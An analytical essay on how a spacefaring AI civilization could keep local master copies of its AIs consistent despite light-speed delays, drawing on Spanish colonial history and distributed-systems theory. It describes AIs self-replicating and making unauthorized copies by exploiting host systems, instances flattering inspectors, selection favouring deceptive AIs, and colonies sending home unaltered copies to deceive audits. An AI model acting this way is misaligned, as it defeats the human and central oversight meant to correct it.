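# Light-speed delay and local master copies in a space-faring AI civilization

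## What a master copy is, and what distance does to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, so it is easy to copy. In a civilization made up largely of AIs, a mind running in one settlement could send a duplicate of itself to the next, along with everything it had learned, including bad habits. A civilization that wanted its AIs to stay alike could forbid this and make every new AI from a master copy, a single protected version that its keepers change only on purpose. Copy authority is the power to make authorized copies and to decide what the master contains. It is held at the centre, the place where the original master is kept, which is usually the home system.

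The arrangement looks workable on one planet, but between stars the speed of light imposes long delays. A settlement that requests a copy must wait years or millennia for it, and corrections to the master travel no faster. A distant settlement will therefore want a local master, with authority to make copies there. If nobody corrects two local masters against each other, they can diverge until each has its own lineage of copies and the civilization has split into several. Nobody has tried any of this, so we have to rely on the history of empires that governed by letter, and on models and proposals from computer science, the study of interstellar probes, and long-term forecasting.

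### One master in one place

A shipyard might employ a thousand AIs, each an instance, or running copy, of the master, and each learning on the job. One finds a faster way to weld. Another finds that flattering the inspectors wins their approval. When the yard needs fifty more workers, it makes them from the master, so the new instances know nothing about either discovery. What an instance learns is lost when the instance ends, unless whoever holds copy authority examines it and writes it into the master. Firms that offer language models already do something like this, since one stored set of weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour) can serve many conversations without being altered by them. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a stricter form for computer simulations of human brains, in which fresh copies of a tested saved state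 keep replacing the ones at work.

The main use of the rule is to stop natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues from three conditions that biologists use: individuals vary, later generations retain the traits of earlier ones, and some traits bring more descendants than others. When all three hold, traits that help their bearers spread become common, whether or not anybody wants them. Hendrycks expects them to hold for AIs, and expects selection to favor deceptive and power-seeking AIs, because an AI that will break the law when it can escape notice has more options than one that never breaks it. He also expects this to happen quickly, because selection acts over generations and software could go through hundreds or thousands of modifications in an hour.

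The shipyard's instances still vary, because they learn different things. They may even reproduce unequally, in a sense. If the flatterer makes AI welders look good, the yard orders more AI welders. But the new ones are copied from the master, so they don't inherit the flattery, and it doesn't become more common.

Animals have a barrier of the same kind. The biologist August Weismann argued in 1892 that heredity runs only from the germ cells (eggs and sperm) to the rest of the body, so a change in a muscle or brain cell is never passed to offspring. Software has no natural barrier like this. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, stresses that evolvable AI will be able to inherit acquired traits, so the civilization would have to create the barrier itself, with rules and guards. Animals still evolve despite Weismann's barrier, because germ cells mutate and every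 animal carries its own. The shipyard's thousand AIs cannot evolve because they all share one master copy, the equivalent of a single germ line, which leaves no heritable differences for selection to act on. The number of master copies therefore matters at least as much as the barrier, and distance increases that number.

Even with one master, the block works only as long as nobody copies an instance directly. The researchers whose work the Hungarian institute describes want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute and complete, which is a hard standard to meet. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite one preprint in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting and another in which they made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks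 they overstate how close it is. Its closeness today hardly matters for a civilization that has already reached the stars, but the experiments are still relevant because they suggest that software doesn't need very exotic abilities to get around a master.

A well-guarded master copy can also get worse through its own updates. Whoever revises it reviews the instances and writes what worked into the master, much as a breeder would. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) takes up Müller and colleagues' distinction between human-controlled "breeder" settings and open "ecosystem" settings. A master copy belongs in the breeder category, which is safer, but Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong too. The breeder of a very complex AI has to judge it by its behaviour, and behavioural tests are bad at finding rare, catastrophic failures. The breeder's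 task is harder still if AIs design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models that situation as a directed walk through an infinite tree of possible programs. Humans decide what counts as success, but the programs determine which successors the keeper of a master copy can choose from.

The rule has a drawback. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that a system which allows only brief copies of one central mind could innovate far less. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may have no easy way to merge back into one mind, and the single version that does best on average may be much worse at each job than that job's specialist. The shipyard loses the faster weld along with the flattery, unless someone does the slow work of telling them apart. A settlement around another star would lose more, because it would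 have more to adapt to.

### Adding distance

The speed of light sets the minimum wait. McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the delay along four possible crew trajectories to Mars in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* and found a one-way maximum of about 22 minutes. NASA's *Our Milky Way Galaxy* gives the width of the galaxy and the distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun. NASA's *What Is a Light-Year?* gives the distance to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. The last column of the table multiplies the round-trip time by 1,000 to show how long the wait would seem to a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human.

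| Distance | One way | Round trip | Round trip in subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, at the longest delay | 22 minutes | 44 minutes | about a month |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.25 years | 8.5 years | 8,500 years |
| A star 100 light-years away | 100 years | 200 years | 200,000 years |
| The width of the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 200 million years |
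| Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 5 billion years |

These are the delays for a signal. A ship carrying the first equipment would take longer, more than 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri at a tenth of the speed of light.

Suppose the centre keeps all copy authority and approves copies one request at a time. Each instance in the colony asks to make one copy, waits for the answer, makes the copy and asks again. The population can then double at most once per round trip. If *N*₀ is the starting number and *T* the round trip in years, the colony has at most *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*) instances after *t* years. Near Proxima Centauri, *T* is 8.5 years. In that time, factories able to double the population every year could multiply it about 360 times, but the centre would allow only one doubling. At 100 light-years, the population could double every 200 years, and on the far side of the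 galaxy, every 200,000 years.

The colony could request copies in bulk. If each approval covers *k* new copies per existing instance, the population multiplies by 1 + *k* every round trip, and a large enough *k* removes the bottleneck. The colony could also request copies ahead of need, based on a forecast. In either case, the centre is authorizing minds based on a report that will be a full round trip old when its answer arrives, and it can't know whether the colony has since had a fire, a war or a change of leadership. A standing permission that large effectively gives the colony the same power to make copies as a local master would.

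Corrections are subject to the same delay, which does more harm when the colony is growing fast. If the colony near Proxima Centauri finds a fault in the master and reports it, the repaired version arrives 8.5 years later. If the colony keeps doubling every year while it waits, it will have about 360 times as many instances by then, all with the fault. Even if the centre finds the fault first, its warning takes 4.25 years to arrive. Strict approval therefore limits the colony's growth, while generous approval lets errors multiply before they can be repaired. The obvious solution is to let the colony fix its own master, which means giving it copy authority.

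Mars is a milder case. A settlement there could probably live with a 44-minute wait for approvals. But about every 26 months the Sun comes between Mars and Earth and disturbs the radio link, and McBrayer and colleagues found that every crewed mission they examined would lose contact for two to three weeks. Controllers put robotic craft into a planned safe mode for that period, but a crew has to keep working, as does a growing colony of AIs.

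Fast minds make all of this worse. At 1,000 times human speed, the 8.5-year round trip to the nearest star takes 8,500 subjective years, which is longer than written human history. An AI that asks the centre a question will have had time to settle the matter itself before the answer arrives. The wait for Mars becomes about a month, comparable to waiting for a letter by sea. The multiplier of 1,000 is only an illustration. Drift depends on how much thinking, learning and copying the colony does between corrections, and that grows with the speed of its minds while the light delay stays the same. Hendrycks's remark that evolution depends on the number of generations, and very little on the number of years, applies here directly.

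A single AI with nothing else to do could pause or run slowly, so that a wait of 8,500 years would seem short. In a colony, this works only if every instance does it. Something has to keep the power on and deal with whatever comes up, and the instances that stay at normal speed will make the decisions.

### Four ways a local master can come to differ

Suppose a settlement gets a local master that matches the original bit for bit on the first day. The problems that can arise after that need quite different remedies.

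Random copying error is the simplest way for a copy to change. Radiation flips a bit in storage, or a copying step misfires. Because nobody designed these changes, most of them do harm or do nothing. The settlement can catch them by comparing several stored copies or by using a checksum, a short number that is computed from a file and will almost certainly be different if the file has changed.

Somebody with copy authority may also edit the local master deliberately, perhaps for excellent reasons. Proxima Centauri flares periodically, and a version tuned to those conditions may do better there than the all-purpose one, which is Hanson's point about specialists. A checksum doesn't help if the people who edit the master also issue the new checksum. The centre would need an independent way to know about the edits, or a reason to trust the editors.

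Missed or reordered updates can make settlements' master copies differ without any error or disobedience. A settlement that loses contact for three weeks may never receive a message sent in that time. Messages can also arrive out of order. McBrayer and colleagues considered a relay craft at a point on Earth's orbit far from Earth, which could pass signals around the Sun but would add roughly five minutes to the one-way trip. A message sent through the relay could therefore arrive after one sent later by the direct route. Suppose the master copy contains a spending limit of 100, and the centre sends one update that halves the limit and another that adds 20. A settlement that halves first ends up with a limit of 70, while one that adds first ends up with 60.

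The last source of difference is that the same text can apply to different circumstances. A master might instruct its copies to look after the people of the settlement where they run. If two settlements quarrel over a comet that both want for its water, the copies in each will try to get it for their own people, and so will work against each other even though their masters are identical. The fault, if it is one, lies in what the centre wrote, since "the people of the settlement" refers to different people in different places.

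### Three things that could stay unified

The comet case shows that "unified" can mean several things. It can mean identical code, where every master has the same text. It can mean identical goals, where the AIs want the same outcome for the same people, however much their masters differ. Or it can mean obedience to one centre, where code and goals may both vary as long as everyone follows the centre's decisions. Any proposal for holding a civilization together has to pick at least one of these, and a civilization can easily have one without another. The two settlements with different spending limits both obey the centre though their code is no longer identical, while the two that want the comet have identical code but opposed goals.

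Identical code is the easiest to check, but it guarantees the least. Identical goals would be more useful, though goals are hard to locate in a mind. Hanson doubts that a large mind's values separate easily from its other parts, and expects that as parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too. If so, a civilization cannot simply lock a small file of goals and let everything else vary. He adds that even minds with identical values can coordinate quite poorly. Two colonies with the same goals can each send their only ship to the same empty star, and neither learns of the mistake until the other's message arrives.

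Obedience depends the most on messages. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that no single capital can govern across light delay in any ordinary sense. Orders will arrive after the facts have changed, and each settlement will need some authority of its own, because a habitat with a failing airlock cannot wait for a ruling from Earth. The essay predicts that shared standards will hold the settlements together when commands no longer can. It deals with human settlements in the solar system, where delays run from minutes to hours, and it argues mostly by historical analogy, so it does not prove that obedience fails at any particular distance. Still, its objection to central rule is much stronger at a delay of four years than at 20 minutes.

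The most complete kind of political unity is usually called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A world government or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. The people under it may pursue different goals, as they do in a liberal democracy.

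Bostrom also uses "agency" more broadly than most readers would expect. If all advanced individuals and cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, they would together count as a singleton, even without a central government. So would a moral code that spread to everyone because its followers favoured one another and could enforce it, provided it was prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole society's actions. In the terms used above, a government or a ruling machine relies on obedience, and converging cultures rely on identical goals. The self-enforcing moral code is a hybrid, since everybody obeys it but no central authority issues orders. Identical software is not on Bostrom's list, and the comet example suggests why it shouldn't be.

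Bostrom says that a government of Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach, and that many singletons could coexist if they were too far apart to affect each other. Settlements at nearby stars fall between these cases, because they are close enough to become a threat to the centre but too far away for it to supervise. If a rebellion breaks out 50 light-years from home, the centre hears of it 50 years later, and its reply arrives a century after the event. Whether the centre still heads a singleton then depends on whether the colonies are independent, and a colony that can edit its master and make as many minds from it as it likes already has much of what independence requires. To keep the whole a singleton, the local masters would have to hold the centre's goals or enforce its rules without waiting for instructions.

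## Overseas empires governed by letter

For three centuries Spain governed colonies in the Americas and the Philippines through letters carried by ship. An exchange of letters between colonial officials and the Council of the Indies, which ran the colonies for the king, took one to two years, according to *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan, 2018), a translation of a 1960 essay. Even a radio signal would take four to eight times as long to travel to the nearest star and back. The empire is therefore an easy version of the problem. Methods that failed there because of distance have little chance of working between stars, where the longer delay may also defeat methods that worked for Spain.

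### The mint at Potosí

The empire's closest equivalent to a local master copy was the mint. The king set the standard for silver coins and licensed distant officials to strike millions of copies. Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, stood beside the richest silver mountain in the world. Viceroy Francisco de Toledo founded its mint in 1574, modelled on the one in Mexico City. Every coin bore the royal arms and the initial of the assayer, the official who vouched for its weight and purity. According to *Corrupción y Dominación Colonial* (Lane, 2015), by the 1640s the mint was often striking nearly five million pesos a year by hand.

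The crown had sold the offices that were supposed to protect the standard. Juan de Figueroa bought the post of assayer at auction in 1632 for 85,000 pesos and leased it to a silversmith, Felipe Ramírez de Arellano. The owners of the main offices lived in Lima and never visited Potosí, and a Jesuit college in northern Spain owned the post of engraver. The deputies who did the work had a good reason to take bribes, because they owed the owners large sums in rent every year.

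In the 1620s and 1630s the mines faltered, because the ore was getting poorer, water was flooding the workings and the indigenous population was falling. A handful of merchants, who supplied nearly all the mint's silver and lent money to the mine owners, began to make up the shortfall in silver with copper. Lane reads the fraud as a credit bubble as much as a theft, since those involved could tell themselves that slightly impure coin would keep the mines going until the next big strike. Francisco Gómez de la Rocha, who had made his money selling coca, joined the fraud around 1640 and became its leading figure.

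Nobody in Potosí could stop them. The town councillors who inspected the mint each year owned mines and refineries, and many were deep in debt to the same merchants. The workers were about 150 enslaved Africans, whose masters made them adulterate the metal at night and threatened to kill them if they talked. Some tried to tell royal inspectors in the mid-1640s and received death threats. Lane thinks their masters may well have murdered them.

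But the coins left Potosí, and people in Genoa and Antwerp had spotted bad ones by 1641. *Los efectos del “Gran Escándalo” de Potosí en España* (Jovel and Jovel, 2003) follows the discovery through Spanish treasury records. In April 1644 the kingdom's chief assayer asked for a secret commission on the debased silver arriving from the Indies. By the summer of 1648 merchants in Seville were refusing the coin until somebody had measured its silver content. When the Madrid mint melted down 2,952 reales of it in September 1650, it recovered enough silver for only 2,203, a shortfall of 25.4 percent. Jovel and Jovel apply that figure to eight years of exports and estimate the loss at nearly ten million pesos. The estimate is rough, because the fraud grew over those years and one batch may not have been typical.

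By the time officials in Madrid knew something was wrong, their inspectors were already failing. The crown recalled one in 1635, after opponents accused him of stirring up a feud between settlers from different parts of Spain. Another went out in 1642 and soon lost his commission over similar accusations. The third, Blas Robles de Salcedo, a judge from the region, wrote to the viceroy in late 1644 that the matter was too dangerous to pursue. The viceroy, who was recommending Rocha for a knighthood at the time, agreed.

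Francisco de Nestares Marín, an inquisitor experienced in rooting out corruption within the Inquisition, finally broke the fraud. Lane dates his appointment to 1647. Jovel and Jovel present it as a response to the complaints of 1648, but he entered Potosí on 11 December of that year, only five months after the first complaint, so Lane's date is more plausible. The king had made him president of the regional high court so that he could order executions without anyone's approval, and the pope had authorized him to take suspects out of churches.

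Two runaway slaves gave Nestares Marín his first testimony. He offered Rocha a pardon for 500,000 pesos. Rocha refused and, by Nestares Marín's account, persuaded a servant to poison his food. Nestares Marín had Rocha garrotted in January 1650 and the assayer Ramírez garrotted four weeks later. Jovel and Jovel list several more death sentences, but Lane says that no further executions followed. Figueroa, who owned the assayer's post, received only a fine of 54,000 pesos.

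More than seven years passed between the first sightings in Europe and the inspector's arrival, enough time for at least three exchanges of letters and perhaps seven. The ocean crossing caused only part of the delay, and the rest came from feuds, patronage and a war that distracted the government in Madrid. If a colony near Proxima Centauri needed the same number of exchanges, it would go uncorrected for roughly 25 to 60 years.

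The bad coin was harder to deal with than the culprits. On 1 October 1650 Philip IV ordered his subjects to hand in Peruvian coin for melting. Most people couldn't tell a good Peruvian piece from a bad one, and trade stopped in some towns. Later that month he decreed that every Peruvian piece of eight would pass for six reales, including the sound ones from earlier decades. Spanish mints spent six to nine months of 1651 melting and restriking coin, while that year's fleet brought more bad coin, which spread across the country before anyone noticed. By Jovel and Jovel's dating, Potosí didn't strike a new design that anybody could recognise until 1653. A centre that discovered a corrupted master would likewise have to distrust every copy, unless each bore a reliable mark of the version it came from.

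### Obeying without carrying out

At Potosí the distant officials were in the wrong, but often the centre was wrong, because its orders rested on old news or on none. The Council liked uniform rules and, as Phelan remarks, sometimes treated the Philippines as if they were another Mexico. Spanish law had a remedy, the formula "obedezco pero no cumplo" ("I obey but do not carry out"). An official who used it acknowledged the king's right to command but took responsibility for suspending the order until the king had heard about local conditions. The reasoning came from Roman law, which held that a prince cannot will an injustice, so an unjust order must come from bad information.

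An official who invoked the formula had to justify himself to the Council at once. The Council could repeat or amend the order, and he could then invoke the formula again, hoping the matter would be forgotten. If he used the formula rashly, he could lose his post or go to prison.

Phelan's example comes from Mexico, where an epidemic in 1576–1579 had killed many of the indigenous people whose labour fed the cities. Decrees of 1601 and 1609 ordered drastic cuts in the work that colonists could demand from the survivors. The viceroys and judges replied that this would turn a threat of hunger into famine, and suspended both decrees. They may have been right about the food, but they were also preserving the forced labour on which the colony's Spanish population lived. A council an ocean away could not easily tell how much of their objection was sound and how much was self-serving.

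An AI civilization could give its local masters the same right to refuse an update, explain why and wait for an answer. This would help a colony whose circumstances had changed since the centre last heard from it. The colony and the centre would no longer run identical code, but the colony would still obey in the looser sense of accepting the centre's right to decide. In Mexico, each use of the formula delayed an order by a year or two. At 100 light-years, each use would delay an update by 200 years. A colony that used it twice would go four centuries without the update, and complying after that would mean undoing most of its history.

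Phelan thinks the Spanish system needed the gap between law and colonial practice, which historians used to treat as a defect. The Council's orders contradicted one another, so nobody could obey them all, and the Council kept control by choosing which failures to punish. The Space Review's essay on space settlement claims that empire depends on simultaneity and that "distance, not ideology, ends empires". Spain's record counts against this claim, at least for delays of a year or two, since Phelan credits the bureaucracy and the Church with keeping the colonies stable for three centuries without relying heavily on troops.

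### Paying agents to stay loyal

The English East India Company, a trading corporation chartered in 1600, had to manage merchants in Asia whose letters took months to reach London. It couldn't watch them bargain, and they traded on their own account alongside the Company's business. *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu, 2005) finds that the merchants' contracts worked because of dismissal and this private trade, which they carried on with the help of Company resources. Salaries and the bonds they posted before leaving did little to keep them in line.

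A man making a fortune in a post had a great deal to lose if London removed him, even if the letter took a year to arrive. The arrangement became dangerous once the Company was a political power in India. *Civil Service in India, Under The East India Company* covers the presents its agents then accepted, the loans they made at high interest, and the decision to send Robert Clive out a second time to reform abuses.

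For AIs, the equivalent of private trade would be something the colony wants and only the centre can supply, such as new designs or scientific results. The threat to cut off this supply works only while the colony expects to need it. A colony that can build everything for itself has little to fear from dismissal, and notice of the dismissal would take years to arrive.

### Which controls survive a longer delay

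Testing samples is the least sensitive to delay. An old coin still shows what the mint was doing when it was struck, and a centre that received a colony's master after 500 years could still measure how far that master had strayed. The colony can also transmit a master at the speed of light, which is impossible with silver.

Yet the assays worked for reasons that may not carry over. Potosí's business was sending silver abroad, so the mint couldn't choose which coins the Genoese would test, and the Genoese tested them because they stood to lose money. A colony that altered its master could send home an unaltered copy and keep using the altered one. The centre would do better to examine copies that came home for some other purpose, if any did. The examiners would also have a harder job than an assayer, who needed to measure only the proportion of silver, set at 93.1 percent by a decree of 1642,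 because nobody has a comparable number for an AI's goals.

Punishment requires a delay shorter than the offender's career. Rocha was garrotted about ten years after he joined the mint. With a light delay of a century, he would have died rich long before the first complaint reached home. AIs need not grow old, but they can be punished after such a delay only if the mind that made the bad decision still exists and is recognisably the same. That may not be true in a colony that revises its AIs every few years.

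The same limit applies to rotation. Lane suggests that mint officials sent from Spain in regular turns might have been less tempted than deputies with rents to pay. Spain did move many of its other officials between posts. Antonio de Morga, whose career Phelan studied, served in Manila, Mexico and Quito. In *Cosmopolitanism, Mobility, and Royal Officials in the Making of the Spanish Empire*, Polo y La Borda Ramos (2017) argues that officials with such careers came to imagine the empire as one connected whole. These careers were possible because a posting lasted longer than the voyage. At a tenth of the speed of light, the voyage to even the nearest star would take a whole career. The centre could transmit a replacement AI much faster, but the officials it was meant to replace would decide whether to switch it on.

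Spain formally inspected its officials in two ways. The residencia was a public review of an official's conduct at the end of his term, and the visita was a secret investigation that could begin at any time. The Marquis of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru from 1607 to 1615, compared them to gusts of wind in the street, which raise dust and rubbish and make everyone cover their heads. Phelan takes this as the view of a man subject to inspection and thinks officials never forgot the threat. But inspections depended on travel. Nestares Marín won promotion to the Council of the Indies in 1656 but couldn't leave until his successor arrived. One candidate died on the way, another declined, and Nestares Marín died in the colony in 1660. Every inspection between stars would be a one-way posting, which is one reason to consider putting a permanent AI enforcer in each colony from the start.

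All these controls were designed for people with private interests. Rocha wanted to be rich, and the deputies had rents to pay. Copies of a single AI might want nothing for themselves, in which case much of the Potosí story would not apply.

What happened after the executions is more worrying because the agent involved seems to have been honest. The centre had sent Nestares Marín to restore the coinage standard, but within about two years he was striking coins below it. His reformed coins were about 91 percent silver instead of 93, and often underweight. An assayer in Lima discovered this by testing coins at random, and the viceroy and the councils in Madrid were furious. Lane has found no evidence that anyone had bribed Nestares Marín. Years of bad money had pushed up prices until minting coins of full purity was no longer profitable, and he was under heavy pressure to keep silver flowing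 to the fleet. He warned Madrid that Potosí would stop producing unless the king suspended a 1.5 percent tax, and he got his way. An AI with perfectly loyal goals could compromise on a standard it was sent to enforce for the same reasons.

At Potosí, Nestares Marín learned how the fraud worked from enslaved men who had every reason to want their masters caught. If all the AIs in a colony were identical and came from one corrupted master copy, there might be nobody there who wanted to report the corruption.

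## Updating distant masters from one centre

Potosí's officials cheated, but even colonies of perfectly honest AIs, all trying to match the centre, would have trouble keeping their masters alike. A company that stores the same data in several cities faces a smaller version of this problem. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s and have proved that some parts of it are unavoidable.

### What the delay rules out

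Suppose the home system and a colony 10 light-years away each have a master that lists the highest safe temperature for a certain reactor. In year 0, engineers at home find that the figure is too high and lower it in their master. In year 3, an AI in the colony needs the figure, and the local master still has the old one. If the AI insists on the centre's current figure, it has to ask for it and wait until year 23 for the reply.

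In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), Gilbert and Lynch proved a general result about such cases, known as the CAP theorem. No system can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Consistency means that the stored copies behave like a single copy, so anyone who reads a value after a change has finished sees the new value. Availability means that every working machine answers every request. Partition tolerance means that the other two properties hold even if the network loses messages, including all the messages between one group of machines and the rest.

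In the proof, the machines are split into two groups and every link between them is cut. Someone writes a new value in the first group, and availability requires the write to finish. Someone then looks up the value in the second group, and availability requires an answer. The new value has not reached the second group, so the answer is the old value, which violates consistency.

The CAP theorem assumes that messages can be lost, but messages between two colonies with working transmitters do arrive. The theorem also sets no time limit on answers, so a colony that took 20 years to answer every question would still count as available. In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Kleppmann (2015) objects that this is far from what people mean by "available" and suggests treating a broken link as a very long delay.

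The computer scientist Daniel Abadi had already extended CAP to cover delay. When the network breaks, a system must give up availability or consistency, and even when it works, the system must give up speed or consistency. Golab (2018), in *Proving PACELC*, turned this into a theorem. Let *w* be the time it takes to complete a change, *r* the time it takes to look a value up, and *d* the shortest time in which a message can cross between the two places. If the system is always consistent, then for a change and a lookup that overlap,

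*r* + *w* ≥ *d*.

The lookup has to return either the new value or the old one. If it returns the new value, a message about the change must have reached the reader before the lookup ended. If it returns the old value, a message about the lookup must have reached the writer before the change ended. Otherwise the writer could have finished first, and the old value would have been wrong. In both cases, either the reader or the writer has to wait while a message travels between them.

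For our two masters, *d* is 10 years. The keepers of one master cannot learn of a change at the other in less than 10 years. They can wait for the news, or act without it and risk disagreeing.

Golab describes a method in which lookups are instant and only changes are slow. Whoever makes a change broadcasts it, waits exactly *d*, and then applies it at home. With a delay of 10 years, the centre announces an update with a start date 10 years ahead, and both masters switch on the same day. This works only if the delay is constant and the message is certain to arrive. A constant delay is more realistic in space than on the internet, where congestion makes delays vary. If the centre wants confirmation from the colony before it switches, the wait rises to 20 years.

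Waiting for a shared start date means the home reactors run for 10 years at a temperature their engineers know to be unsafe, or for 1,000 years if there are colonies 1,000 light-years away. For a safety repair, a sensible centre would correct its own master immediately and accept a mismatch while the news travelled. Start dates make more sense for changes such as a new message format, where a mismatch does more harm than a delay.

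According to the results Kleppmann surveys, causal consistency is the best guarantee available if nobody is willing to wait. It means that nobody applies an update before the earlier updates it builds on. This handles updates that arrive in the wrong order, like the two changes to the spending limit. If the second message names the first as its predecessor, the colony can hold the second until the first arrives. But naming the predecessor does not help if the centre and the colony both change the limit before either has heard from the other.

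Kleppmann mentions COPS, a database that places a leader in each data centre. It keeps strict consistency within each data centre and causal consistency between them. A colony with a local master could work the same way, with one current version inside the colony and updates from everywhere else appearing late but in causal order.

### Voting across light-years

The centre could be spread across several places, with the keepers of several masters deciding on changes by majority. Paxos is a widely used method for doing this with computers, and *Flexible Paxos* (Howard, Malkhi and Spiegelman, 2016) sets out its two phases step by step.

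With five masters, a keeper who wants a change first sends the others a proposal number. Each keeper who has not already promised a higher number promises to ignore lower ones and reports the last proposal they accepted, if any. Once three of the five have promised, the keeper who wants the change must put forward the highest-numbered proposal mentioned in the replies. If there are none, that keeper may propose something new. The decision is final when three keepers accept it. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, so anyone who later proposes a different change will hear about the decision from that member.

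If the masters are at least 10 light-years apart, each phase takes at least 20 years and a decision takes at least 40. A keeper who has won the first phase can stay on as leader and skip it for later decisions, which cuts each one to about 20 years. The centre could cut voting time to hours by keeping three of the five masters in the home system. The colonies could still vote, but the centre would never need their votes because the three home masters would form a majority.

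Howard and colleagues found that Paxos is stricter than it needs to be. The groups that approve updates don't have to overlap with one another, as long as each overlaps with every group that could install a new leader. With ten masters, any three could approve an update if replacing the leader takes eight. A civilization might like this because three masters near home could handle routine updates quickly. But if a disaster destroyed the home system, including the leader and those three masters, the remaining seven would be one short of the number needed to choose a new leader. The surviving colonies would then have to do without updates or break the rule, and if they broke it separately they might end up with several centres.

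Paxos also relies on every member following the procedure. It tolerates machines that stop and messages that get lost, but a keeper who promises one thing and does another can break it. Other methods tolerate some dishonest members, but they need more members and more messages.

Bitcoin has no fixed list of voters. Computers around the world, called miners, compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger, on average about every ten minutes. *Bitcoin as an Interplanetary Monetary Standard with Proof-of-Transit Timestamping* (2025) concludes that this competition is impractical even between Earth and Mars, because the one-way delay of 3 to 22 minutes and the radio blackouts would prevent miners from staying synchronized. Martians could still verify the ledger, pay each other locally and settle with Earth later. Earlier work had suggested using longer intervals between blocks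 at greater distances to keep the competition fair. For a ledger shared across 10 light-years, that would presumably mean waiting years for each block.

### Merging without asking

Some changes need no vote, and *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) gives a test for finding them. A program is monotonic if new information can add to its conclusions but never forces it to withdraw one. In symbols, if the information *S* is part of the information *T*, then the output *P*(*S*) is part of *P*(*T*). By the CALM theorem, a program can run consistently without coordination exactly when it is monotonic.

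"This reactor design has failed somewhere" passes the test because once a colony has seen a failure, no later message can make the claim untrue. "Nobody uses this design any more" fails because a message already on its way could refute it. Deletion depends on the second kind of claim. Before the centre can safely delete an old set of instructions from the master, it has to hear from every colony that the colony no longer depends on them. The article's example is a computer network clearing its memory, where a machine that deletes an apparently unused object may later receive a message showing that another machine was using it.

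In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) applies the idea to decisions, using the example of an election with three voters. If the first two ballots are for the same candidate, an official can announce the winner at once, because the third ballot can't change the result. If the first two ballots differ, the official can safely report that nobody has a majority yet, but can't safely close the polls, because that would rule out results the missing ballot could have produced. Colonies voting on a change to the master could therefore adopt the change as soon as enough votes in favour had reached them. To reject it for good, they would have to hear from enough of the others or agree to stop counting.

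Programmers have built this kind of merging into ready-made data types. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, 2018) lists two requirements for them: anyone can change any copy without coordinating with the other copies, and any two copies that have received the same changes, in whatever order, end up in the same state. A master could use several of these types.

| Part of the master | Merge rule | What goes wrong |
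|---|---|---|
| Reports of faults and accidents | Keep every report from both sides | Very little, though the file keeps growing |
| Number of copies made | Add the two tallies | The total is right but cannot enforce a limit |
| List of approved designs | If one side approves a design while the other withdraws it, withdraw it | A repaired design may disappear |
| A single setting, such as a temperature limit | Take the latest change, or keep both until somebody chooses | One side loses its change, or nobody knows which value to use |
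| Goals and learned skills | No rule that anyone knows to be safe | Two sound versions could make an unsound mixture |

The rule for resolving conflicts can determine which designs stay on the approved list. Suppose two colonies have accidents with the same airlock design. The first withdraws the design, repairs it and approves it again, while the second only withdraws it. When their messages cross, a rule that favours approvals puts the airlock back on both lists, and a rule that favours withdrawals removes it from both. Preguiça points out that neither result is correct in itself. Favouring withdrawals seems wiser for safety equipment, but it discards the first colony's repair.

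Distance makes such collisions common. Two changes collide if each was made before news of the other arrived, so for colonies 100 light-years apart, a change at one can collide with any made at the other up to a century before or after. Resolving collisions by keeping the latest change favours colonies whose clocks run ahead, and a colony could win disputes by dating its edits in the future.

The tally of copies has a different weakness, which is that it may reveal a broken limit only after the fact. Suppose the civilization allows 1,000 copies of a dangerous specialist. Two colonies each make 600, each believing the total is still under the limit, and their tallies later merge correctly to 1,200. The centre can prevent this by giving each colony a quota of 500 in advance, though a colony that runs out cannot quickly borrow from one that has plenty left.

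Records and tallies merge well, and simple settings merge tolerably if everyone accepts the rule beforehand. Goals are much harder to merge. A program could combine two colonies' documents line by line and give every colony the same result, but one that neither of the two would have endorsed. Lineages that meet after a long separation would need rules about whose values prevail, which a data type cannot provide.

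AI developers already merge what separately trained copies of a model have learned. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which groups of processors each train a copy of one language model independently for hundreds of steps, then combine the changes to its weights. With eight groups, the resulting model performed as well as one trained in constant contact, with 500 times less communication. In 2025 Zachary Charles and colleagues found that the method kept working as models grew to billions of parameters, and that with careful tuning it could outperform ordinary training. But these copies stayed similar enough to combine because they started each round with identical weights, worked towards the same target, and were apart only briefly. Copies that had spent centuries learning different things, and perhaps redesigning themselves, might have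 no matching parts left to average.

### Chasing the frontier

A correction also has to reach colonies that didn't exist when the centre sent it. Suppose the frontier, meaning the outermost colonies and probes, leaves home in year 0 and moves outward at an average speed *v*. In year *t* it is at a distance *vt*. A correction that leaves home in year *T* at the speed of light, *c*, has by then covered *c*(*t* − *T*). It catches the frontier when the two distances are equal, which gives

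*t* = *T* / (1 − *v*/*c*).

If the centre finds a fault after 100 years and sends the repair at once, the results are as follows.

| Average speed of the frontier | Year the correction catches it | Distance from home |
|---|---|---|
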